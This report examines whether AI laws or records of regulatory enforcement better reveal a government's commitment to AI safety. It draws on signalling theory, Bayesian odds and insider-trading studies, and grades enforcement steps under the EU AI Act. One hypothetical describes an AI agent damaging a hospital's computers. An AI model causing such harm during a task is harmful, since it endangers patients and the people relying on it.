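# Enforcement Records and Enacted Laws as Evidence of a Government's Commitment to AI Safety

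## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI safety law is a binding rule that requires companies to find and reduce the dangers of the AI systems they build or sell. Governments began to adopt such rules in the early 2020s, and three bodies of law now cover most of the companies that train the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. In China, a company must file a public-facing AI service with the authorities before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and AI, runs the filing procedure with its provincial offices. In the United States, the laws on "frontier developers", the companies that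 train the most capable models, are state laws enforced by state attorneys general. California's attorney general can sue under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026.

Foreign ministry officials and the analysts who advise them read another country's AI laws to find out whether its government worries about severe AI risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over a system. This matters because limits on a country's own AI developers cost money and may reduce its military advantage, and a government will accept these losses more readily if it expects its rivals to accept them too.

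In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis examined the general form of this problem using Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters who all keep to their posts catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who suspects that the others will run off after a hare does better to chase one himself, although everyone then ends up with less. According to *Robert Jervis* (Snyder, 2000), much depends on how likely each hunter thinks the others are to defect. Similarly, an official who mistakes a decorative foreign law for a sincere one may back limits at home that nobody reciprocates, while an official who dismisses a sincere law as decoration may help start a race that neither government wanted.

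Knowing what the other government did is not enough to judge its commitment, because the same act can come from different motives. A Japan Times commentary on AI and international signalling (2023) gives military examples. Moving civilians out of a tense area may be a precaution but look like a step toward war, and withholding weapons may look like abandonment. AI laws can be ambiguous in the same way. A ministry might order tests of chatbots because it fears a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or because it fears a chatbot that talks freely about politics.

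### From an adopted law to a power in use

When a newspaper reports that a country "has regulated AI", any of four things may have happened. The legislature may have adopted a law. A duty in that law may have taken effect, so that a company that ignores it is breaking the law. A regulator may have gained the power to act on a breach by demanding documents, ordering changes, imposing a fine or suing. Or the regulator may have used that power, usually against a particular company. Long gaps can separate these events, and a law that reaches one stage may never reach the next.

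In the EU, the duties on providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

For the twelve months between those dates, a provider could be in breach of the AI Act while the AI Office had no formal means of responding. According to an alert of 3 August 2026 from Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, the office spent that period supporting implementation, receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, likewise writes that the office could engage providers informally before August and compel them afterwards. The absence of European fines in the spring of 2026 was therefore not evidence about European resolve. In California, the duties under SB 53 and the attorney general's power to sue both date from 1 January 2026,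 so an absence of enforcement there that spring would have been at least some evidence.

Compliance dates also differ by model. According to Wilson Sonsini, providers of general-purpose models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two models from the same company can therefore have different deadlines, and missing documents for the older one may not be a breach.

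Legislators can also move a date after they have adopted it. The EU's AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Anyone who had credited the EU with the high-risk duties because they were in the adopted text was counting obligations that no company yet owed.

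Regulators start using their powers well before they issue fines. They usually follow an escalation ladder, which runs from informal contact through requests for information and formal proceedings to fines and finally withdrawal of a product from the market. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. Its duties on the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X (formerly Twitter), followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, yet Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated the law as a formality adjusted once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He offers no measurements to support this, but it is plausible, because answering a formal request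 takes lawyers' time and a false answer can bring penalties.

Compliance dialogues are hard to place in this scheme. The AI Office describes them as its preferred first tool, and they may well change a company's conduct. But the office can hold them without enforcement powers, as it did in the year before August 2026, and outsiders may never learn what was said. The dialogues are worth recording, but they are weak evidence that a regulator is willing to use compulsion.

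### What counts as commitment

A foreign observer wants to know whether a government is committed to AI safety, meaning that it is willing to make sacrifices of its own to reduce severe AI risks. Two kinds of evidence are available, though neither is the commitment itself. The enacted text is a law or binding rule as adopted, whether or not anyone has applied it yet. The enforcement record is the dated list of what a regulator has done under its powers: requests, investigations, orders, penalties, removals, and lawsuits.

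A government bears "costs of its own" when it pays for evaluators who could have worked on something else, slows a domestic company it wants to succeed, or offends an ally whose companies it regulates. It gives up less when it imposes costs on a foreign company, unless that company's government retaliates. Commitment in this sense comes in degrees and may vary within a government. A safety regulator can be strongly committed while the finance ministry that sets its budget is not.

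"Commitment" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as two separate mechanisms by which international institutions might influence states, and a commitment there is a constraint on later behaviour. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a provider can offer "commitments" to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission may then make them legally binding. The willingness that this report calls commitment is instead a disposition, which observers have to infer.

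The restriction to severe risks matters just as much, because a regulator can be busy for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The AI Act contains both kinds of duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the dangers, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Since August 2026, a business that offers a chatbot must also tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and a business that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Suppose a regulator fined a dozen companies in one year over missing chatbot notices. The fines would be good evidence that the government dislikes the deception of consumers, but a government that regarded all talk of AI catastrophe as nonsense would have the same reasons to impose them, since voters resent being fooled and a notice costs the industry little.

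The same applies even more strongly to censorship. A state that wants to control public speech will police chatbots closely because they produce speech, even if no model could ever help anyone build a weapon. A government deeply worried about severe risks is about as likely to order an app removed for its political answers as a government indifferent to those risks. The order's likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and it should change an observer's opinion very little.

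The boundary is not always clear. A cybersecurity duty protects customers' data and also makes it harder for a criminal group to steal a dangerous model. Officials who spend years testing chatbots for forbidden content gain staff, procedures and access to companies that they could later use to address other hazards. But a government may have this capacity for a long time without wanting to use it on anything but speech. The provision that a regulator cites and the harm it names in its decision are better guides than the title of the law.

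### Signals, indices and the cost of an act

Scholars of international relations have studied for decades how one government can learn another's intentions when the other has reasons to mislead. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act that its sender means others to read, such as a diplomatic protest or the preamble of a statute, and its meaning depends on an understanding between them. A signal doesn't guarantee its own truth, since a dishonest government can issue it as easily as an honest one. An index is conduct that the observer believes is tied to what the actor is or intends, and is therefore hard to fake. Snyder describes indices as behaviour "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake", and he identifies Jervis's pair with what later writers call cheap talk and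 costly signals. The two pairs match only loosely. A budget line in an annex written for accountants costs nothing to print, but it may still be an index because nobody drafted it to impress foreigners.

On this view, most enacted text is a signal, while a regulator's routine decisions are closer to indices because it makes them for domestic reasons. But once a government learns that foreign analysts count fines, it can stage a fine for them to see, and that fine would be closer to a signal.

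James Fearon, also a political scientist, asked what makes a deliberate signal believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to attach a cost to a message. They can sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. This spending does not by itself make a later retreat any more painful. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. For example, a leader who makes a public threat suffers nothing while he keeps his word, but domestic audiences may punish him if he backs down. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the tying of hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s looked for ways to make American security guarantees credible. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they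 do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war once a challenge comes. Fearon acknowledged that real crises do not always follow the model's logic.

Fearon wrote mostly about threats, but his reasoning also applies to a government that professes concern about AI and wants others to believe in its restraint. In the late 1980s, American leaders had to decide whether Mikhail Gorbachev's talk of cooperation was genuine. The Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe were persuasive because a leader with expansionist plans would have been unlikely to order them. Similarly, a costly signal of concern about AI is an act that a government without that concern would be unlikely to take, because it would have to give up too much.

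Hiring model evaluators and building test facilities sinks costs. Announcing an enforcement date ties hands only to the extent that missing the date would hurt the government, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties suggests that the original date did not bind it tightly. Formal proceedings against a large company can do both, because they use up scarce staff and make a quiet retreat embarrassing. A statute with no enforcement staff and no enforcement date does little of either, apart from whatever effort the legislature put into the fight to pass it.

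Real observers often read acts differently from the careful observer described above. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Political leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, and sometimes ignored costly acts altogether. Intelligence agencies relied on military inventories, which they were practised at counting. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether any of these observers judged correctly, so her work cannot show which indicators deserve trust.

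It does suggest where judgements about AI laws will go wrong. A minister may be convinced by how sincere a counterpart seemed at a summit, while an agency may base its assessment on the number of registered AI services because that number is easy to obtain. Yarhi-Milo also expects observers who already distrust a government to explain away even its costly gestures as deception or domestic politics. If a European fine on an American AI company cited a severe risk, one reader in Washington could see the fine as proof of concern about that risk, and another could see it as a disguised tariff.

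## Why acts of enforcement can say more than laws, and when they do not

If Europe fined an American AI company, observers would disagree about the motive. They could partly settle this by asking how likely a government unconcerned about severe risks would be to impose the same fine. The usual argument for treating enforcement as stronger evidence than legislation depends on the same question, since indifferent governments often pass laws but seldom bother to enforce them.

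Some legislators pass a law because they fear the harm in question, while others want to match a neighbouring country, reduce press criticism or have something to announce at a summit. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) describes how bodies such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD asked or advised their members to adopt securities laws. Many emerging markets did. By the end of 1998, about 80% of emerging markets had a law against insider trading, which means dealing in a company's shares on information that the public does not have, but about 70% of those with a law had never enforced it. Pakistan's rule was specific and unambiguous, while the American one, Rule 10b-5, does not contain the phrase "insider trading". Yet the United States was the first country to enforce such a ban, so judging the two governments by the wording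 of their rules would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Enforcing a law puts a greater burden on a government than passing one. A regulator that opens a case has to commit staff time and prepare to defend its decision in court. The company's employees, shareholders and allies in parliament will complain to ministers. A government that doesn't care about the harm has little reason to put up with this.

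However, a government may care about a problem and still fail to enforce its laws on it. Bhattacharya and Daouk list a lack of political will as one reason laws go unenforced, along with poorly funded regulators, a high burden of proof and unfriendly courts. In a rich country, though, poor funding is partly the government's choice.

### The likelihood ratio, with a worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes the comparison exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. An observer who thinks a government as likely to be committed as not has odds of 1 to 1, and odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. The rule is:

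odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the government is committed) ÷ P(evidence, if it is not)

This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured, and starts with even odds that a government is committed to AI safety. If 90% of committed governments and 60% of uncommitted ones pass a certain kind of AI safety law, the likelihood ratio for passing it is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Passing the law therefore moves the odds to 1.5 to 1 and raises the probability of commitment from 50% to 60%. If, among governments with such a law, 40% of the committed ones and 10% of the uncommitted ones take a costly enforcement step in the period under study, the likelihood ratio for that step is 4. Taking it moves the odds to 6 to 1 and raises the probability to about 86%.

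In this example, enforcement is much better evidence of commitment than passing the law, even though nearly all committed governments pass the law and most never take the enforcement step. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely committed governments are to take a given step than uncommitted ones, and that ratio can be high only if the step is rare among the uncommitted.

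The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who gives the foreign government a 10% chance of being committed starts with odds of 1 to 9. The law raises that chance to about 14%, and the enforcement step raises it to 40%. The sceptic and the neutral observer still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but both have raised their estimates substantially.

Failure to act is also evidence, though weaker. If 60% of committed and 90% of uncommitted governments with the law take no costly step, the likelihood ratio for inaction is two-thirds, and the neutral observer's estimate that the government is committed falls from 60% back to 50%. This assumes that both kinds of government had the time and occasion to act.

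Likelihood ratios can be multiplied safely only when each piece of evidence adds new information. A regulator that has fined one company already has the staff, legal theory and reputation to fine another, whatever its motive. If the first fine has a ratio of 4, a second in the same campaign might therefore have a ratio of only 1.2. Ten fines for the same minor breach may together be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

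### Evidence from other fields

Nobody can check these ratios directly, because there is no set of governments whose commitment to AI safety is known. Researchers in finance, development economics and international relations have compared rules with how they are applied, and three of their studies address a similar question.

The nearest study is Bhattacharya and Daouk's *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), which recorded when each of the 103 countries with stock markets first banned insider trading and when it first prosecuted someone for it. Insider-trading laws existed in 87 of the countries, but only 38 had ever brought a prosecution. Before 1990 the figures were 34 and 9. After controlling for other influences, the study found no change in the cost of equity (the return investors demand for holding a country's shares) when a country introduced its law, but a significant fall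 after its first prosecution.

The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000) describes an earlier version of the study, which used monthly data from 1969 to 1998 for developed countries and from 1988 to 1998 for developing ones. The two economists used the average monthly return on the main share index as a crude measure of the cost of equity. At first the laws themselves seemed to lower it. That effect disappeared when the economists allowed for how easily investors could trade in each market, and also when they allowed for exchange-rate risk, openness to foreign capital or other shareholder protections. The effect of enforcement remained after such adjustments, at about 5% on average.

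Countries may prosecute when their markets are already improving. Bhattacharya and Daouk addressed this possibility in their 2009 paper by treating both the law and its enforcement as possible results of changes in the cost of equity. With this approach, they found that an unenforced law was associated with a higher cost of equity than no law at all in emerging markets. They did not find this in developed countries.

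A law that most governments have is poor evidence of commitment. Suppose that half of the 103 governments were serious about insider trading. Since 87 had a law against it, about 69% of the others must have had one even if every serious government did, and the law's likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1.45. Prosecutions were rare enough that their ratio could be much higher. The same arithmetic will apply to AI laws as more countries adopt them.

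The market result should be applied to AI with some care. Share prices may have moved because insiders stopped cheating, because investors revised their view of the regulator, or both, and only the second resembles what a foreign ministry is trying to do. Governments also want cheap capital for their companies, so prosecuting an insider can serve their ordinary economic interests. Limiting a leading AI developer usually goes against those interests, so uncommitted governments should be less likely to enforce such limits, which makes enforcement better evidence of commitment. A lack of cases, however, is harder to interpret in AI. Insider trading goes on everywhere, so The Economist could reasonably read a lack of prosecutions as lax supervision. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so a year without a case may mean that none of them broke the law.

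Development economists have compared what the law requires of companies with what companies experience. The World Bank's *Doing Business* project recorded how long it should take by law to start a firm, obtain a construction permit or clear goods through customs. Its informants were mainly lawyers, judges and notaries in 189 countries, according to a 2015 summary by LIRNEasia, an Asian policy research group. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared these legal requirements with the World Bank's surveys of firms. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues write in *Doing business in a deals world* that the comparison showed *Doing Business* did not give an accurate picture of a country's business environment. The project's method assumes that firms get their permits according to the rules and that agencies really examine applications before approving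 them.

*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier study of Africa, found the same gap, reporting that the legal measures were "virtually uncorrelated" with firms' answers. The gap was wider where the formal burden of regulation was greater, because heavier procedures left more room for private deals. Firms that escaped the official costs still paid to avoid them.

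These surveys covered ordinary businesses in countries with weak administrations, and frontier developers in California or Beijing differ from them in both the kind of company and the kind of state. The finding applies best where a regulator lacks the skills its duties require. If a law requires a safety assessment before a model's release, a reader of the statute will assume that someone competent studies the assessment, but that may be untrue even in a rich country. A stricter law then doesn't guarantee stricter practice. Comparisons of AI policy tend to have the same weakness as *Doing Business*. According to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the main trackers count the volume of governance and not its quality. The most direct remedy is to ask the companies what happened to them, as Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett did.

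The third study is a reason to be cautious about good compliance records. In the 1990s some international law scholars argued that states mostly keep their treaties, that enforcement has little to do with it, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording or lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied to them in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, which imagines a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

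Governments choose which treaties to join, so they can pick ones that require little change. Downs and colleagues therefore look at the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The interim agreement from the American-Soviet SALT arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and SALT II left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Both agreements fitted the two sides' plans. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

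In a simple model of a trade treaty, deeper tariff cuts need longer punishments for cheating, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two states start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each does better for a while by cheating, and the other can respond by raising its own tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if the punishment lasts two periods. With future gains discounted at 5% a period, even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%. Trade history fits this pattern. Members of the old trade agreement, GATT, used sanctions only once, and a losing party could veto a ruling. When they agreed to open their markets further, they also gave the new World Trade Organization deadlines and near-automatic approval of retaliation.

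Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude. They also concede that some agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons without strong enforcement provisions, although the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

The argument is easier to apply to domestic AI law than to treaties, because a regulator has authority over the companies and can punish one without starting a trade war among them. The selection problem remains, since legislators who want a law with few opponents can write down what the big developers already do, and the result will be excellent compliance and no fines. An observer should therefore judge an AI duty by comparing it with the companies' conduct in the year before the legislature adopted it. The study also implies that strict enforcement of an easy duty is weak evidence of commitment, because the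 regulator has given up very little.

### Three tests for an act of enforcement

Any single request, order or fine needs checking before it is given a ratio as high as 4. The checks are whether it concerns severe risk, whether the enforcing government bears the burden, and whether the regulator had a choice. Each helps estimate how often an uncommitted government would have done the same.

Much of what regulators do about AI does not address severe risk. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026), which draws on a tracker of AI rules around the world, lists the dominance of privacy, data protection and cybersecurity first. Some cybersecurity cases bear on severe risk, but most privacy cases do not, so ranking countries by their number of AI enforcement actions would mostly measure their concern for personal data. In China, regulators usually focus on speech.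 The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls information control a central goal of the country's three most important sets of AI rules up to that year, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Those rules also contain much else, including limits on price discrimination.

Enforcement is weaker evidence of commitment when a regulator acts only against foreign developers, because an uncommitted government might do the same to help domestic competitors. If 30% of uncommitted governments in the worked example would take the step because the target is foreign, instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33. The observer's estimate that the government is committed then ends up at 67% instead of 86%. Action against a national champion is stronger evidence, because protectionism cannot explain it.

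China's content rules show that a government may be willing to harm its own industry for reasons other than AI safety. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* says that the rules on generative AI put a significant burden on providers, and that heavy control of training data probably makes their models worse. The Chinese government accepts these harms in order to control speech.

European regulators have the opposite difficulty, because most of the largest developers whose models they supervise are American. But they can still face retaliation from abroad. The United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country over his role in the Digital Services Act. When the United States punishes officials for regulating American companies, a European government now takes a political risk by bringing a case against one of them.

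Discretion matters because the law requires much of what regulators do. They must register what companies submit, answer certain complaints, and publish reports on fixed dates. An uncommitted government would do most of this too. A case that a regulator opened on its own initiative, when it could have done nothing without anyone noticing, is much better evidence of what its officials want.

But discretion also lets a government choose whom to punish. *Deals versus Rules*, by Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, opens with a line from Oscar Benavides, president of Peru in the 1930s: "For my friends, anything; for my enemies, the law." A fine on a domestic company whose founder has fallen out with the leadership seems to pass the tests of cost and discretion, but may have nothing to do with safety. The observer should check whether better-connected companies did the same thing and what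 happened to them.

An order would pass all three tests if it made a favoured domestic developer delay a model until the developer removed a weakness that helps users make a pathogen, and if no complaint or deadline had forced the regulator to act. Few governments will issue such an order. An act that fails a test should get a lower ratio, but it may still be worth recording for what it shows about the regulator's skills and staff.

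### When the law itself is the better evidence

The main objection to ranking enforcement first is that some laws are costly to pass. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a centre for security and technology policy at Georgetown University, looks at this from the perspective of a government that wants foreigners to believe it. The paper applies to AI the four types of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Two of them, tying hands and sinking costs, are Fearon's. The paper's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate models, and its examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms and investment in test facilities. The other two types are installment costs, which a government continues to bear in the future, such as continuing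 verification of AI systems, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start and can partly recover later, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count some regulation as a costly signal even before a regulator has punished anyone. Whether a particular rule counts depends on who bears the burden. A licensing system costs the state money if officials examine each application, and loses it political support if companies resist. An online register that companies fill in themselves costs the state almost nothing. Continuing verification, which is close to a working regulator's daily work, is an installment cost because the government can stop funding it at any time and others may notice.

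They also point out that signalling requires transparency, which can conflict with privacy and security. A regulator that finds a dangerous capability in a model may have good reasons not to publish the finding, so the most relevant acts of enforcement may be missing from the public record.

The same likelihood ratio formula applies to laws that are politically difficult to pass. Suppose that a bill would force the country's leading AI companies to delay releases, that they campaign against it, and that ministers give up other plans to get it through. Perhaps 60% of committed governments would pass such a bill, and only 10% of uncommitted ones. The ratio is 6, so the law alone would make a neutral observer 86% confident that the government is committed, the same level that the law and the enforcement step reached together in the first example. It is therefore worth checking who opposed a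 bill, what the government traded away, and how much of the original draft survived.

A law can also create obligations that reluctant later ministers cannot easily escape, by letting citizens or companies go to court to make a regulator act. Enforcement that a court orders is weak evidence of the current ministers' commitment, and better evidence of the commitment of the legislature that gave the court this power and the state that obeys its judges. Private lawsuits can sometimes replace the regulator's work altogether. La Porta and colleagues (2006) found that private enforcement and compulsory disclosure benefited securities markets, while public enforcement had little effect. Bhattacharya and Daouk reply that private suits work best when victims know who harmed them, but insider trading is anonymous.

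Like insider trading, severe AI risks seem hard to police through private lawsuits. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and a safety law is meant to stop a disaster before anyone has been harmed and can sue. Private lawsuits can still enforce duties to publish information, because it is easy to prove that a document is missing.

Companies may also obey a law before anyone is punished under it. Bhattacharya and Daouk suggest that some people comply with unenforced laws out of conscience, concern about the disapproval of those around them, or fear of even a small chance of a penalty. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* reports that stricter insider-trading laws are generally associated with more widely spread share ownership, more accurate prices and more active trading, so a law's text may matter even though the cost of equity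 did not respond to it. These are only associations, and countries with strict laws may differ in other ways.

Bhattacharya and Daouk show that an unenforced law can make matters worse if only some people obey it and the forbidden act hurts others while protecting the person who does it. In a lawless town, for example, a ban on carrying guns disarms only the law-abiding, and the outlaws do better than before. They say their result does not apply to pollution, because polluting does not protect the polluter from other people's pollution. AI safety has features of both cases. Skipping safety tests does not protect a company from a catastrophe that a rival causes, but it does protect the company from losing customers to rivals that skip theirs. If that commercial pressure is strong, a law that only careful developers obey will shift business toward careless ones, so a committed government would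 have good reason to enforce it early.

Laws also differ in how easily a later government can undo them. In December 2023, Daniels discussed the Biden administration's executive order on AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (CSET lists the article as *Costly signaling*) and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy. The order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). A president can issue or withdraw an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature, so an observer can give a statute more weight.

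Enforcement records have the same weakness when governments change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. That is a different promise from regulating its companies, but two of the obstacles the paper identifies also apply here. The type shift problem is that models of costly signals usually assume a state's character stays fixed, but officials leave and those who stay change their minds. The power shift problem is that a cost that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made a country far richer or stronger. A fine that hurt a developer in 2026 might barely affect the same company a few years later, and a government that gave up little by restraining its developers in 2026 might refuse to do so when a decisive lead over its rivals was at stake. An observer should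 therefore record which government was in office for each act. After a change of government, a statute that the new leaders have defended in court or voted to keep is better evidence about them than a fine their predecessors imposed.

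## How to collect and grade an enforcement record

Before judging how much an act of enforcement reveals, an observer has to find it and describe it correctly. This takes some care because regulators publish a great deal about AI that is not enforcement, and they do not publish all of their enforcement actions.

### Collecting the acts

The first step is to establish when the regulator could first have used each of its powers, since the dates can differ within one law. The AI Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For general-purpose models, the date also depends on the model's age, according to PPC Land's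 *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Dates also differ by country. Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) reports that Italy published the last of its implementing laws on 8 October 2026. The lack of Italian cases in September 2026 is therefore no evidence that Italian regulators were reluctant to act, although Italy's slowness in passing those laws may be evidence about its government.

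The next step is to list the regulator's own announcements by date, then add sources that the regulator does not control. Court filings help because a company that contests an order usually has to describe it. Parliamentary answers reveal facts that a press office would be unlikely to volunteer. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* draws on one such answer, from the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Journalists also uncover actions that the regulator confirms only when asked. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Commission spokesperson told the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

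When the only source for an investigation is an unnamed official, the report belongs in the record under its own label, with the outlet and the date, but it should not affect the grade until the regulator, the company or a court document confirms it. An official who talks anonymously may want to frighten a company or stop a case by exposing it. Two newspapers that quote "a person familiar with the matter" may also have spoken to the same person.

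### The escalation ladder

In a list of enforcement actions, a phone call and a product recall each take up one line, so the observer needs a way to grade them. The escalation ladder grades them by the burden each step puts on the regulator and the company. The EU's rules for general-purpose models set out the steps in unusual detail.

**Informal contact** takes some staff time on both sides. The company can usually decline it without penalty, and the regulator makes no commitment. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission told providers that it might use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient. A formal step after a dialogue may therefore mean the dialogue failed.

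**A voluntary request** only requires the regulator to write a letter and read any reply. For example, the AI Office can send "simple" requests about certain AI systems that it supervises directly. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer these, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider of a general-purpose model must supply the information the Commission asks for in a binding request. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider's lawyers and engineers may spend weeks on the answer, and officials need enough expertise to notice what it leaves out.

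**Formal proceedings** make it harder for the regulator to drop a case. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to comment on preliminary findings and, on request, access to its file, while protecting other companies' business secrets. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a decision. The provider has to pay for its defence, and its investors and customers may learn that it is under suspicion.

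**A model evaluation** uses a regulator's scarcest staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before the powers began, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it starts an evaluation. *Article 92*, also on the European Commission's site, allows evaluations to check compliance only if the information already gathered is insufficient. It also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the EU's panel of scientific experts. The company may have to give the evaluators its source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

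**A corrective order** requires the company to change something, such as a safeguard or a release plan, which can cause delays and lost sales. The regulator has to know which change would reduce the danger, and it shares the blame if it is wrong.

**A fine** takes money from the company, and very often the regulator spends years in court over it. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. An observer should record the fine imposed as a share of the company's turnover, because the maximum shows only what the law allows.

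**Restriction or withdrawal** closes a market to the company. It also hurts every business that has built a product on the model, and these businesses will complain to the government.

The ladder ranks steps by cost, but a regulator can take them out of order. The Commission may evaluate a model without opening proceedings. In urgent cases, it may also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. Numbering the steps from one to eight helps with sorting, but the numbers show only rank, and adding them would treat seven phone calls as equal to one fine.

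### What to write down for each act

Eight fields for each enforcement action are enough for most purposes: the date, the authority, the legal basis, the target and its nationality, the type of risk, the step reached, the trigger and the outcome. The tests of burden and discretion use the target's nationality and the trigger.

The type of risk is the hardest part to code, because official labels are broader than they sound. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks. A case about a "systemic risk" may therefore have little to do with mass casualties, so the observer has to code the harm that the regulator named in its decision.

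The document itself is the best source for an entry's date and step. The commentary on Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests to AI developers to 29 August 2026 and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and the title as "Simple request for information". His firm represents providers, so he was closer to the letters. The requests may have been published five days after they were sent. Despite the word "simple" in the title, Article 91 obliges providers to supply what the Commission requests, so the entry belongs at the binding step unless the letter itself makes a reply optional.

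An investigation, a subpoena and a lawsuit over the same event count as one entry, at the highest step reached. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, and a state attorney general announces an inquiry, subpoenas the developer's test results and then sues, the record has one entry, a lawsuit. All three steps follow from one decision to pursue the company. The entry also lists the dates of the inquiry and the subpoena, which show how fast the regulator moved. If each step counted separately, a slow regulator that announces every stage would look more active than one that goes straight to court.

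### A worked example: the ban on "nudification" apps

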